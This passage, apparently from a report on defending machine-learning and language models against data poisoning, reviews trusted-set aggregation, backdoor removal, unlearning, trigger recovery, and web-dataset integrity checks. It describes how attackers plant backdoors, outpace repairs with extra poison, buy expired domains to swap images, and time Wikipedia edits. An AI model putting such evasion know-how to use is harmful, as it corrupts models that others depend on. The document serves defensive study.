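With 20% of participants hostile, FLTrust's error on six datasets was at most four percentage points higher than that of ordinary averaging without an attack. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, an attack designed for FLTrust left its error at 20%, while taking the median of the proposals gave an error of 82%. Cao and colleagues also report that FLTrust withstood up to 90% hostile participants on one version of the handwritten digits task. Across all six datasets, they report that it tolerated the tailored attack until roughly 40% to 60% of participants were hostile.

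FLTrust also resisted a backdoor attack, which succeeded at most 3% of the time, compared with 100% on several datasets under ordinary averaging. That attack relies on oversized changes, which FLTrust shrinks. The attack tailored to FLTrust was designed only to raise the overall error, so the tests don't show how well FLTrust would resist a backdoor attack built to get past it.

*Zeno (2018)* also scores proposed changes, by estimating how much each would reduce the model's error on a small sample of data that the server holds. Its proof holds even if all but one of the participants are faulty. A change that improves the model on ordinary data and also plants a backdoor could still get a good score.

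Later attacks have produced conflicting results for FLTrust. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), two of whom had helped design FLTrust, noticed that earlier attacks kept changing direction, which partly cancelled their effect. Their attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction at the start and pushes the model that way in every round. If the model stops moving in that direction, the attacker sends smaller changes until they get through again. They report that, with one fake participant for every five genuine ones, PoisonedFL raised the error by at least 15.84 percentage points on every dataset and against every defence they tried, including FLTrust.

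In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) ran PoisonedFL against FLTrust and found that it lowered accuracy by at most 7.2 points. Their own attack, in which infected devices poison the model without communicating with each other, lowered accuracy by at most 8.83 points under FLTrust but by up to 81 points under other defences. Under FoolsGold, which looks for participants that act alike, the drop was up to 56 points. Differences in setup may explain part of the disagreement between Xie and colleagues and Mouri and colleagues over PoisonedFL. Xie and colleagues gave most participants uneven data and used a random tenth of them in each round, while Mouri and colleagues mostly gave them similar data and used all of them. If so, FLTrust is weaker in conditions closer to those on real phones, where people's data differ and few devices take part at once.

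Mouri and colleagues also object to FLTrust in principle, because a server in federated learning is not supposed to store any participant's data. But the root dataset doesn't have to come from participants. Cao and colleagues point out that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to produce such a dataset.

### Is the untrusted data worth keeping?

A developer with a trusted set could also train on that set alone and discard everything else. The attacker could then add any amount of data to the web without affecting the model, but the model would learn nothing from the honest part of the discarded data.

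For estimating an average, the formulas allow a rough comparison. The average of k trusted samples, each made up of d numbers, is typically about σ√(d/k) from the truth. Setting this equal to the error of the best candidate in the list gives

k = d × α / log(2/α).

If d is one million, a defender with 10% honest data would need about 33,000 trusted samples to do as well without the untrusted data. With 1% honest data, it would need about 1,900, and with 0.1%, about 130. A million honest samples hidden among 99 million hostile ones are therefore about as useful as 1,900 trusted samples. The attacker can make honest samples less useful just by adding hostile ones.

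These figures leave out constants and use a guarantee that holds for any distribution of honest data with limited variance. If the honest data follow a bell curve, better methods could raise the 1,900 to something like 200,000, but they may need far more data than this example has.

The FLTrust experiments give stronger evidence for keeping untrusted data. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the 100 trusted images had an error of 21%. Adding the participants' proposals reduced this to 5%, or 6% when a fifth of the participants were hostile and used the tailored attack. A hundred images were enough to recognise bad proposals but too few to learn the task well. The comparison might be very different with 10,000 trusted images.

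Some developers use trusted data to select training data from the web. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe how the developers of DINOv2, an image model, started with curated collections such as ImageNet, searched 1.2 billion web images for similar-looking ones, and kept 142 million, or about 12%. Gupta and Passerone warn that pipelines like this are still open to poisoning because the selected images come from unvetted sources. An attacker could try to get past the selection by slightly altering a picture from ImageNet, which is public.

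Language models need so much text that a fully trusted pretraining set is hard to assemble, but a more restricted one is possible. In 2025, Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, and found both competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar computing power. Leaving out most of the web therefore doesn't necessarily make a model of that size much worse.

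However, an open licence is no evidence that a text is honest. The Common Pile includes wikis, questions and answers from public forums, and openly licensed web pages, all of which strangers can write. Old books and court records are much harder to poison, because an attacker would have had to act decades ago or tamper with the archive. A developer who wanted protection from poisoning, and not just from copyright claims, would have to keep the old books and records and drop much of the rest.

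Training only on text saved before a certain date would block attackers who started after that date. But like holding back new data, it leaves the model out of date and doesn't remove poison already in the saved text.

### Who vouches for the trusted set

Every method in this section assumes that the trusted set is clean, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if it isn't. An insider could poison the set, or the defender could unknowingly collect it from a poisoned website. Several people can check each example by hand in a set of 100, but not in a set large enough for pretraining. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 6,500 working years to read 260 billion tokens, the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Readers might also miss poison written to look ordinary. The defender of a set that size has to rely on trusting its publishers, and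 whoever controls the list of approved publishers becomes a target for bribery or political pressure.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a company's own staff to write. Having staff write them keeps outsiders' poison out of that stage but doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from the pretrained model.

A clean trusted set can also fail if it is unrepresentative. Cao and colleagues tested this by increasing the share of the root dataset that came from a single class. The table gives error rates without an attack and under the attack tailored to FLTrust. Both tasks have ten classes, so a balanced set has 10% from each, and random guessing has a 90% error rate.

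| Share of root dataset from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate imbalance in the root dataset did little harm. When 80% of it came from one class, the digit model still worked without an attack, but under attack it did no better than guessing, even though every trusted image was correctly labelled. A developer who tested such a set only without an attack might think it was good enough.

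A trusted set for text is likely to be unbalanced in predictable ways. Staff at a technology company write mostly in a few languages, and established publishers cover some countries and subjects much better than others. A developer who uses such a set to judge the rest of the web may discard honest text in small languages, as a strict filter can, and training on the trusted set alone leaves out all of that text. Adding trusted writers in more languages would help, but the developer would then need people who can check their work.

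## Repairing a poisoned model without finding all the poison

Filters, votes, caps and trusted sets all act before or during training. If they fail, the developer has a poisoned model already in use. A developer who could identify every poisoned sample could delete them and train again. But poison that got past one search may well get past the next, so a useful repair has to work even when some or all of the poison hasn't been found.

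### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Sometimes even a thorough search can't show whether a model has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest company hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that lets the company change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell this classifier from one trained honestly.

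In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The method avoids asking the model the question that the attacker prepared for. In *Backdoors in ML*, notes from an MIT lecture, Alam and Saalmann (2026) give the example of a calculator that gets a few sums wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number r, uses the calculator to compute (x + r) + (y − r), repeats this with other values of r, and takes the most common answer.

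The same trick works for any linear function f, because f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). The defender subtracts the model's output at r from its output at x + r. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99, with 100 wrapping around to 0, and the true function multiplies by 7. The correct output for 12 is 84, but an attacker has made the model output 0. The defender picks r = 55. The model correctly outputs 69 for 12 + 55 = 67 and 85 for 55, and 69 − 85 = −16, which wraps around to 84.

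The two queries, r and x + r, are each equally likely to be any number, so if the model is wrong on a share δ of all inputs, each query has a chance δ of getting a wrong answer. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 2δ. If δ is 1%, the defender gets the right answer at least 98% of the time, even if the attacker chose x. Taking the majority of three attempts with different values of r lowers the chance of error to at most about 0.12%, and five attempts lower it to less than 0.01%.

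The attack budget in this defence is the share of inputs, δ, that the finished model gets wrong, whether the attacker used 250 poisoned samples or a billion. Attackers have a reason to keep this share small, since a backdoor that spoils ordinary answers is easy to notice. Once δ reaches 25%, a single attempt may be wrong half the time, so repetition can no longer guarantee the right answer.

The defender can check δ by testing the model on clean samples. Goldwasser and colleagues say this takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, or about 10,000 if δ is 1%. They assume the attacker controls the model but cannot change the real relationship between inputs and correct answers. A defender whose test data also contain poison can't rely on the result.

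An older method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input and takes the model's most common answer for nearby inputs. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers for every input near the target, which hardly affects overall accuracy. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues spreads its queries over all possible inputs, so an attacker would have to corrupt the answers for a large share of them, which would noticeably reduce accuracy.

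### Why the method does not yet work for language models

Real measurements don't wrap around, so if the inputs are points inside a bounded region, x + r may fall outside it, and an attacker who chooses x also influences where the query lands. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through x, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. They then extend the line through the model's two answers to estimate the answer at x, repeat this several times and take the median.

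For a linear function of n numbers, this needs clean samples only to check accuracy, while learning the function from scratch needs on the order of n. But the two points usually lie far from x, so small errors in the model become larger errors in the answer. When n is 100, the basic proof guarantees an answer within 1 unit of the truth only if the model is within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. A second version reduces this growth somewhat and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, provided that any noise in the true labels doesn't come from the attacker.

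The method also covers polynomials. For a polynomial of degree d, the defender needs d + 1 points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. Ignoring constants, that factor is 160,000 when n is 100 and d is 2. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender who wants to recover the exact function can't avoid growth of this kind.

The third class consists of functions of yes-or-no inputs in which every pattern that affects the answer has at least a certain weight. It includes functions that depend on only a few inputs and decision trees with few levels. The defender queries the suspect model to find the patterns that matter, which the queries will reveal if the model is accurate, and then estimates each pattern's weight from clean samples. This produces a new model that doesn't depend on anything the attacker chose.

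All three cases need a known rule that connects the right answer for one input to the right answers for random others, as when a sum follows from two other sums. Nobody knows such a rule for language, where the right reply to a medical question doesn't follow from the replies to two random prompts. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. The proofs also assume that inputs follow a known, even distribution, which is far from true of the prompts people write.

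### Returning to a clean checkpoint

A more ordinary repair uses checkpoints, the copies of a model's parameters that developers save during training. If a checkpoint predates the attack, the developer can go back to it and continue training on other data, which removes the effect of all later poison, including samples nobody has found. But the developer has to know when the attack began, and any undiscovered poison in the new data can plant the backdoor again.

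Rollback takes little compute if the attacker reached only the fine-tuning data, because the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat the shorter stage. It saves much less compute if the attacker reached the pretraining data, because developers usually shuffle those documents. With 250 poisoned documents placed at random, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the first one appears after 0.4% of training on average, so returning to the last checkpoint before it means starting almost from scratch.

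A checkpoint from somewhat later might still be usable. By 40% of the way through training, the model would have seen about 100 poisoned documents, which were too few to plant the backdoor in those experiments. However, those 100 might make a later attack easier, and nobody seems to have tested this.

A developer who trains on data in the order it arrived is more likely to find a clean checkpoint from late in training. This approach relies on the same dates as temporal aggregation, so an attacker who can get new content backdated can undermine both.

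### Unlearning when some of the poison is missing

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen samples had never been in its training data. Most research on it was motivated by privacy laws that let people ask a company to delete their data. In that setting, the company knows exactly which samples to remove. Retraining without them gives the ideal result, and researchers try to get close to that result with less computation.

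Even full retraining can fail to repair a poisoned model, because any unidentified poison is still in the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the poison a defender has to find. They put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and changed all their labels to a single class. They gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, chosen at random, and measured how often the repaired model correctly classified new images with the patch.

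Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement when the defender had found less than 80% of the poison. Even finding 80%, which left 100 poisoned images in the data, was not enough for a successful repair. The pattern was similar when Goel and colleagues poisoned only 100 images, or 0.2% of the data.

The arithmetic is the same for repairing a model as for filtering its data. If a backdoor needs 100 poisoned samples to survive, a defender has to find more than 80% of the poison when there are 500 poisoned samples, and more than 98% when there are 5,000. An attacker can therefore make a repair fail by adding more poison, without changing the backdoor.

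Like retraining, further training on the remaining data did poorly because those data still contained the unidentified poison. The exception was Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the parameters it estimates to be most important for the identified poison relative to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when the defender had found only 10% of the poison (50 images).

Averaged over the different shares of identified poison, the repair lowered accuracy on other images by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5%, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The method also failed completely on a different attack, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. A few parameters seem to store the link between the patch and the wrong label, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many. An attacker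 who knew this might design a backdoor that is also spread over many parameters, but Goel and colleagues did not test attacks designed to resist unlearning.

It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Choosing the version of the model with the best overall accuracy can leave the backdoor in place, because the backdoor hardly affects that accuracy. Goel and colleagues instead scored each version by giving equal weight to its overall accuracy and to the share of identified poisoned samples on which it changed its answer. This assumes that the identified samples resemble the rest of the poison. If the attacker planted several backdoors and the developer found samples from only one, the score wouldn't measure whether the others had been removed.

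In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues also tested several practical unlearning methods for large neural networks, which approximate the effect of retraining with less computation. These methods had worked in other settings, but they failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning. The researchers see some signs that unlearning could be useful, but conclude that it currently offers limited benefit over retraining.

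Knowing all the poison doesn't guarantee a successful repair either. *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods, assumes that the developer has identified every poisoned sample, and still finds that results vary greatly with the type of attack and the setting. One method, PGU, could maintain the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images, but not 5,000.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing repair methods still get rapidly worse when the defender has found less than 80% of the poison, and that they fail when the poisoning is large-scale.

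A developer with trusted data can also try to repair the model without finding any poison. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports defences that repaired image models after every attack tested, while lowering accuracy by at most two percentage points. The defences used a trusted set of 500 images for CIFAR-10, or 1% of the data, and 2.5% of the data for ImageNet. These results are much better than those of most unlearning methods, but the comparison is rough because the attacks differed.

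### Whether later training removes the poison

Developers fine-tune language models after pretraining anyway. If this removed backdoors, it would be a free repair.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this by training models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned text. Their four attacks aimed to make the models produce gibberish, express false beliefs, comply with harmful requests or reveal their hidden instructions. They then turned the models into chatbots in the usual way, by fine-tuning them on example answers and then applying direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

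When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after both steps. The gibberish attack persisted even at 0.001%. By contrast, the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' additional tests did not persist through later training.

The amount of poison may explain part of this difference. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model made up 0.00016% of its data, about a sixth of the 0.001% that Zhang and colleagues report as the lowest share to survive. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be about 1,550 documents of the same length, and 0.1% would be about 155,000. Planting a backdoor seems to take a fixed number of documents. If making it last does too, 1,550 might be enough at any size, but the experiments don't settle this.

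In either case, an attacker who can keep adding data can add much more than the minimum. Ordinary fine-tuning data also contains few examples that could correct a backdoor, because the people who write it don't know the trigger. A developer who does know the trigger could add it to many prompts and train the model to answer them normally.

### Recovering the trigger

Blocking a known trigger is simple if it is one fixed phrase. But a trigger can also be a property that many inputs share, such as a sentence structure or a writing style. Each time the developer blocks one of these inputs, the attacker can write another, so the developer has to work out what the property is.

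Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot use the labels of poisoned examples alone to plant a rule that is easy to use but too hard for a defender to work out, like the secret key behind a digital signature. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn it by repeating the same training.

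Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful as the number of examples grew. When he chose the key so that finding the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the defender nor the attack did better than chance.

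This result doesn't apply to the undetectable backdoors of 2022, because their makers control the training process. An attacker who can only add data is weaker, unless he can encode the secret in the inputs as well as the labels, a case Kaneko's proof doesn't cover.

The defender needs examples to recover the rule that determines which inputs set off a backdoor. After an incident, a developer may have one or two such inputs, whereas the attacker may have used hundreds. The developer can get more by trying to provoke the model, or by using existing methods that search for triggers inside it. Kaneko found that examples labelled by one such method were good enough for moderately complex rules, but that more complex rules required more examples. Recovering the rule lets the developer screen inputs or train against the behaviour, but does not itself remove the backdoor.

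### Tracing a failure back to its data

If someone catches the model misbehaving, the developer can trace the failure back to the training data behind it. Shawn Shan and colleagues developed a method for this in *Poison Forensics* (2022). It groups training samples by their effect on the model's parameters, then uses unlearning to test whether the failure weakens without a given group. If it doesn't, the method treats the group as harmless and sets it aside. It then divides the remaining data into smaller groups and repeats the test until mostly poison is left.

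Another approach uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's answer to one input would change if a given training sample had counted for slightly more or less. This avoids retraining the model for every sample. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to find and unlearn poison, including poison from a type of attack that leaves all the labels correct.

Both approaches need at least one input on which the backdoor visibly worked, so they can't help before the attacker uses it. They also need the exact data the model trained on. A developer who kept only a list of web addresses may find that the attacker has since changed or deleted the pages. Both approaches would need much more computation for hundreds of billions of tokens than for the image collections on which researchers usually test such methods.

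An attacker can make poison harder to trace by planting more than the backdoor needs. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, removing up to 400 of the 500 poisoned images did not repair the model. A search that removes one group of training examples at a time and checks only whether the backdoor still works could therefore miss every poisoned group. The search would have to measure small changes in the model's confidence instead.

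The developer could also use the poison it has found to train a detector for the rest. Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible if the known samples are few and the manipulation is subtle. In their experiments, the defender had at most 500 poisoned images, each described by 3,072 numbers.

Poison is easier to find when developers keep good records of each sample's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has been done to it since. A developer who traces ten poisoned pages to one website can delete everything from that site, including poison they haven't found. The records may also serve as evidence against the attacker later.

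### Repair while the attack continues

An attacker who is still adding data can plant a new backdoor after each repair. How much a repair achieves then depends on three periods: the time A from a repair until the next backdoor works, the time D until someone notices it, and the time R that the next repair takes. If this cycle repeats and the developer keeps the model in use throughout, the share of time during which the model has a working backdoor is

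(D + R) / (A + D + R).

The table gives some illustrative values.

| Next backdoor works after | Time to notice | Time to repair | Share of time with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 days | 30 days | 75% |
| 30 days | 60 days | 3 days | 68% |
| 30 days | 7 days | 3 days | 25% |
| 390 days | 60 days | 30 days | 19% |

The model is clean more than half the time only if the developer can notice and repair an attack in less time than the next attack needs to work. Making the repair ten times faster helps little if nobody notices the backdoor for two months. The last row shows the effect of slowing the attacker down, for example with a vote among 24 monthly models, which takes about 13 months to overturn if all of them start clean. If nobody ever uses the trigger where the developer can see it, D has no limit and the repair never begins.

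The formula also assumes that the attacker waits for each repair to finish before starting again. A persistent attacker would keep posting during the repair. If the developer retrains on newly collected data and this takes longer than planting a new backdoor, the repaired model may already contain one when it is released. The developer can avoid this by using only data from before the attack, but the model will then be out of date.

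Attackers can also slow the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes attackers who submit data as users and then ask the company to delete it. The company uses a fast form of unlearning that adjusts the model without retraining it. As *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains, each adjustment introduces some error, and the company has to retrain from scratch when the error passes a set limit. The attackers design their data so that deleting it causes as much error as possible, which forces full retraining more often.

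Training many base models on separate partitions of the data can make repairs faster, because the developer has to retrain only the models that used the deleted samples. This advantage shrinks as the poison reaches more partitions. If the developer has grouped the data by source, deleting a whole website means retraining only one model, but an attacker with hundreds of Sybil identities can still force the developer to retrain hundreds of models.

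## Checking that web data has not been changed before collection

Months or years can pass between when someone chooses a web page or picture for a training set and when a developer downloads it. If an attacker changes it in between, even a careful check of the original won't catch the change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini and colleagues, measured how exposed real datasets were to such changes and proposed ways to prevent them.

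Many image datasets contain links instead of pictures, including those published by the non-profit LAION, according to its *Questions, answered*. An attacker can replace the pictures behind the links. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its users see different things at the same address. They use "frontrunning" to mean a malicious edit timed just before a scheduled snapshot, such as Wikipedia's.

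### How exposed the datasets were

Carlini and colleagues measured the exposure to split-view poisoning by looking for expired domains that a registrar was offering for sale. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the share an attacker could buy multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | On expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Pictures buyable for $1,000 |
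|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 200 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 230,000 |

Older lists generally contain more expired domains, but an attacker who buys expired domains from the large recent lists can control far more pictures for the same money. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with text, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the training data.

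The attacker can't edit the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose pictures whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 pictures with that word in the caption and replaced them with one unrelated picture. The trained model gave the unrelated picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. A similar attack, meant to make an image generator's safety filter flag harmless pictures as indecent, worked for 90% of them. Each target required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten labels in the first attack would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

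An attack on an old list also depends on people still downloading the pictures on it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that Wikipedia's snapshot program works through articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. If it reached an article nine hours after starting last time, it will probably do so again. About a third of reverted edits stay up for more than an hour, so an attacker who can closely predict when the program will reach an article has a good chance of getting an edit into the snapshot. The paper estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, assuming one attempt per article and no blocked accounts. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to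 poison, and the estimate for one of them was 25.3%. Smaller editions often have more predictable snapshots, and developers of multilingual models tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily.

### Recording a hash when the data is chosen

A cryptographic hash protects against split-view poisoning. It is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel of a picture produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The maintainer computes the hash H(x) of each picture x and publishes it with the link. A user who later downloads a picture x′ keeps it only if

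H(x′) = H(x).

This check can reject any number of changed pictures. It works only if the maintainer recorded each picture's hash before the attacker changed the picture, and if users run the check.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets began to offer SHA-256 hashes, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pictures that *DataComp* (2023) introduced, has a SHA-256 field labelled "Safeguard for data poisoning". By July 2025 people had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times, according to Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*

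Even when a dataset publishes hashes, the scripts people use to download it may not check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, included hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of their study had no hashes.

The check also rejects harmless changes. Websites resize pictures, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, all of which change the hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals from 2018. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. It would discard nearly 700 pictures for every one that an attacker with a total budget of $1,000 could have bought control of. LAION-400M's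 maintainers made the hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so checking it would keep most pictures that have only been changed in these ways. The COYO-700M dataset includes a perceptual hash for each picture. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check offers little protection against deliberate changes.

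Downloading sooner reduces the loss, because fewer pictures have changed. Maintainers could also distribute the pictures themselves, but storage costs, privacy and copyright often prevent this. A developer that keeps its own copy from the first download at least avoids the same risk with each new model.

Hashes help less with general web crawls, which are the main source of text for language models. Common Crawl saves whatever is on a page when its crawler arrives, and nobody has chosen an earlier, trusted version to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues suggest using a picture and caption only if they appear together on many different websites. That would force an attacker to poison many sites, but it would also discard everything honest people publish in only one place, and an attacker with enough Sybil sites could still poison the data.

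### Making snapshots harder to time

Wikipedia could defend against frontrunning by copying its articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on the English edition at 2.5 hours. If a randomly ordered snapshot takes 24 hours, an edit that survives 2.5 hours has about a 10% chance of being copied. This is higher than the 6.5% they estimated for the current system, but that figure is a deliberately low estimate of what an attacker could do, so randomising wouldn't necessarily make matters worse.

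A persistent attacker can repeat an edit each time someone reverses it. If each edit stays up for 2.5 hours, about ten would cover the whole day, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil accounts could do this automatically. Collecting data at random times therefore works like a filter that catches 90% of poisoned samples, because the attacker has to do about ten times as much work. Repeating an edit ten times in a day is also likely to get the article locked.

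Some dataset builders instead use a delay, which Carlini and colleagues also propose for Wikipedia. For *Public Domain 12M* (2024), a collection of openly usable pictures, the builders read the metadata on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's media library, then waited two weeks before collecting the pictures. An attacker could use this delay to replace good pictures, so builders should record a hash of each picture at the start and accept later changes only from people they trust. The US National Security Agency and five partner agencies (NSA, 2025) recommend both using hashes and changing the timing of snapshots.

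### Signatures and content credentials

A list of hashes is useful only if the list is genuine. Someone who broke into a maintainer's server could replace a link and its hash together. To prevent this, the maintainer can add a digital signature by signing the list with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list. The attacker can't produce a valid signature for a changed list without stealing the private key.

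A dishonest maintainer could still sign different lists for different users. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of everything a maintainer releases, so that users can check that they all received the same data. Browsers already rely on similar logs to detect false certificates for websites.

Tools for signing datasets already exist. *Sentry* (2025) adapts Sigstore, a system for signing software, to datasets and models, and focuses on hashing these large files quickly enough. Signing seems to be more common for finished models than for datasets. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a 2025 announcement that NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. But *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers on open model hubs rarely sign a whole release. Even a signed model may have learned from poisoned data.

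Individual files can carry signatures too. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for content credentials, which are signed statements about where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the credential is cryptographically tied to the file, and camera makers have built support for credentials into their products, starting with a Leica in October 2023. But credentials are optional, and taking a screenshot, re-encoding a file or uploading it to most platforms removes them.

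Few pictures on the web have content credentials. Published counts cover news photographs, not training sets, but developers collect their pictures from the same web. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, checks the pictures on major news sites each month. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports content credentials on 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes an earlier run in which 15 of 6,845 images had them, and four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. A developer who accepted only pictures with credentials would discard more than 99% of such images.

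The credentials have security flaws. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that an attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed file without breaking the signature. Programs that verify credentials also don't have to check whether the issuer has revoked the signing certificate. Someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but one of Adobe's tools still accepted the signature months later. Legitimate files can also fail verification. A picture from Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

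Until C2PA fixes the timestamps, the date in a credential can't replace the developer's own record of when it first saved the file. The basic credential also identifies only the device or program that produced the file. Naming a person or publisher takes an additional identity statement, as EIDR's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* explains. IPTC now keeps a list of certificates belonging to real news organisations, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026).

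Most data will reach a developer without any credential, so the developer has to keep its own provenance records. For each sample, these could include the web address, the date of the first download, the hash and any later processing. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) compared existing provenance tools and found that none covered everything a developer needs. *Content ARCs* (2025) proposes linked registries in which AI developers could look up a file's origin before training on it.

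### An altered page and a false one

Suppose a hospital's web page gives the maximum daily dose of a painkiller as 4 grams. A dataset maintainer chooses the page in March and records its hash. In June the hospital lets the domain expire, and an attacker buys it and changes the dose to 8 grams. A developer who downloads the page in July finds that its hash doesn't match the recorded one and discards the page. If the hospital had signed the original page, the changed page would also fail the signature check, because buying the domain doesn't give the attacker the hospital's private key.

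Now suppose the attacker starts a health website in January, writes that 8 grams is safe and signs the page with his own name and key. The maintainer chooses this page in March as well. In July the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the records of who wrote the page and when are correct. The developer trains on it. The attacker didn't have to defeat any of the checks, because none of them tests whether the painkiller dose is right. A valid signature ties a statement to a key and shows that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't make the statement true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. In IPTC's earlier run, OpenAI was the most common signer, with six of the 15 credentials.

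An attacker who can keep publishing will find it easier to post a false page than to change an existing one. A false page costs about as much as an expired domain, and he can add more at any time. If he later corrects a false dose on the page, a developer who saved it before the correction still has the false version, with a matching hash.

The records are still worth keeping because other defences can't work without them. A developer needs the date of each page to hold a vote among models trained on different months of data, and needs to know which pages the same person signed to cap the influence of each source. But one person can hold 500 keys, so a developer who caps the influence of each key still has to find out how many people hold the keys.

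## What laws and official guidance require of AI developers

Most of the defences described so far are optional. A binding European Union law mentions data poisoning, but the relevant duties don't start until December 2027. A 2025 US law also mentions it but covers only the Defense Department and its suppliers. Otherwise, developers in the US and the UK mostly have voluntary guidance. None of these texts specifies how many poisoned samples, months of poisoning or hostile sources a developer has to withstand.

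### The EU AI Act's rule on poisoned data

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets many of its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

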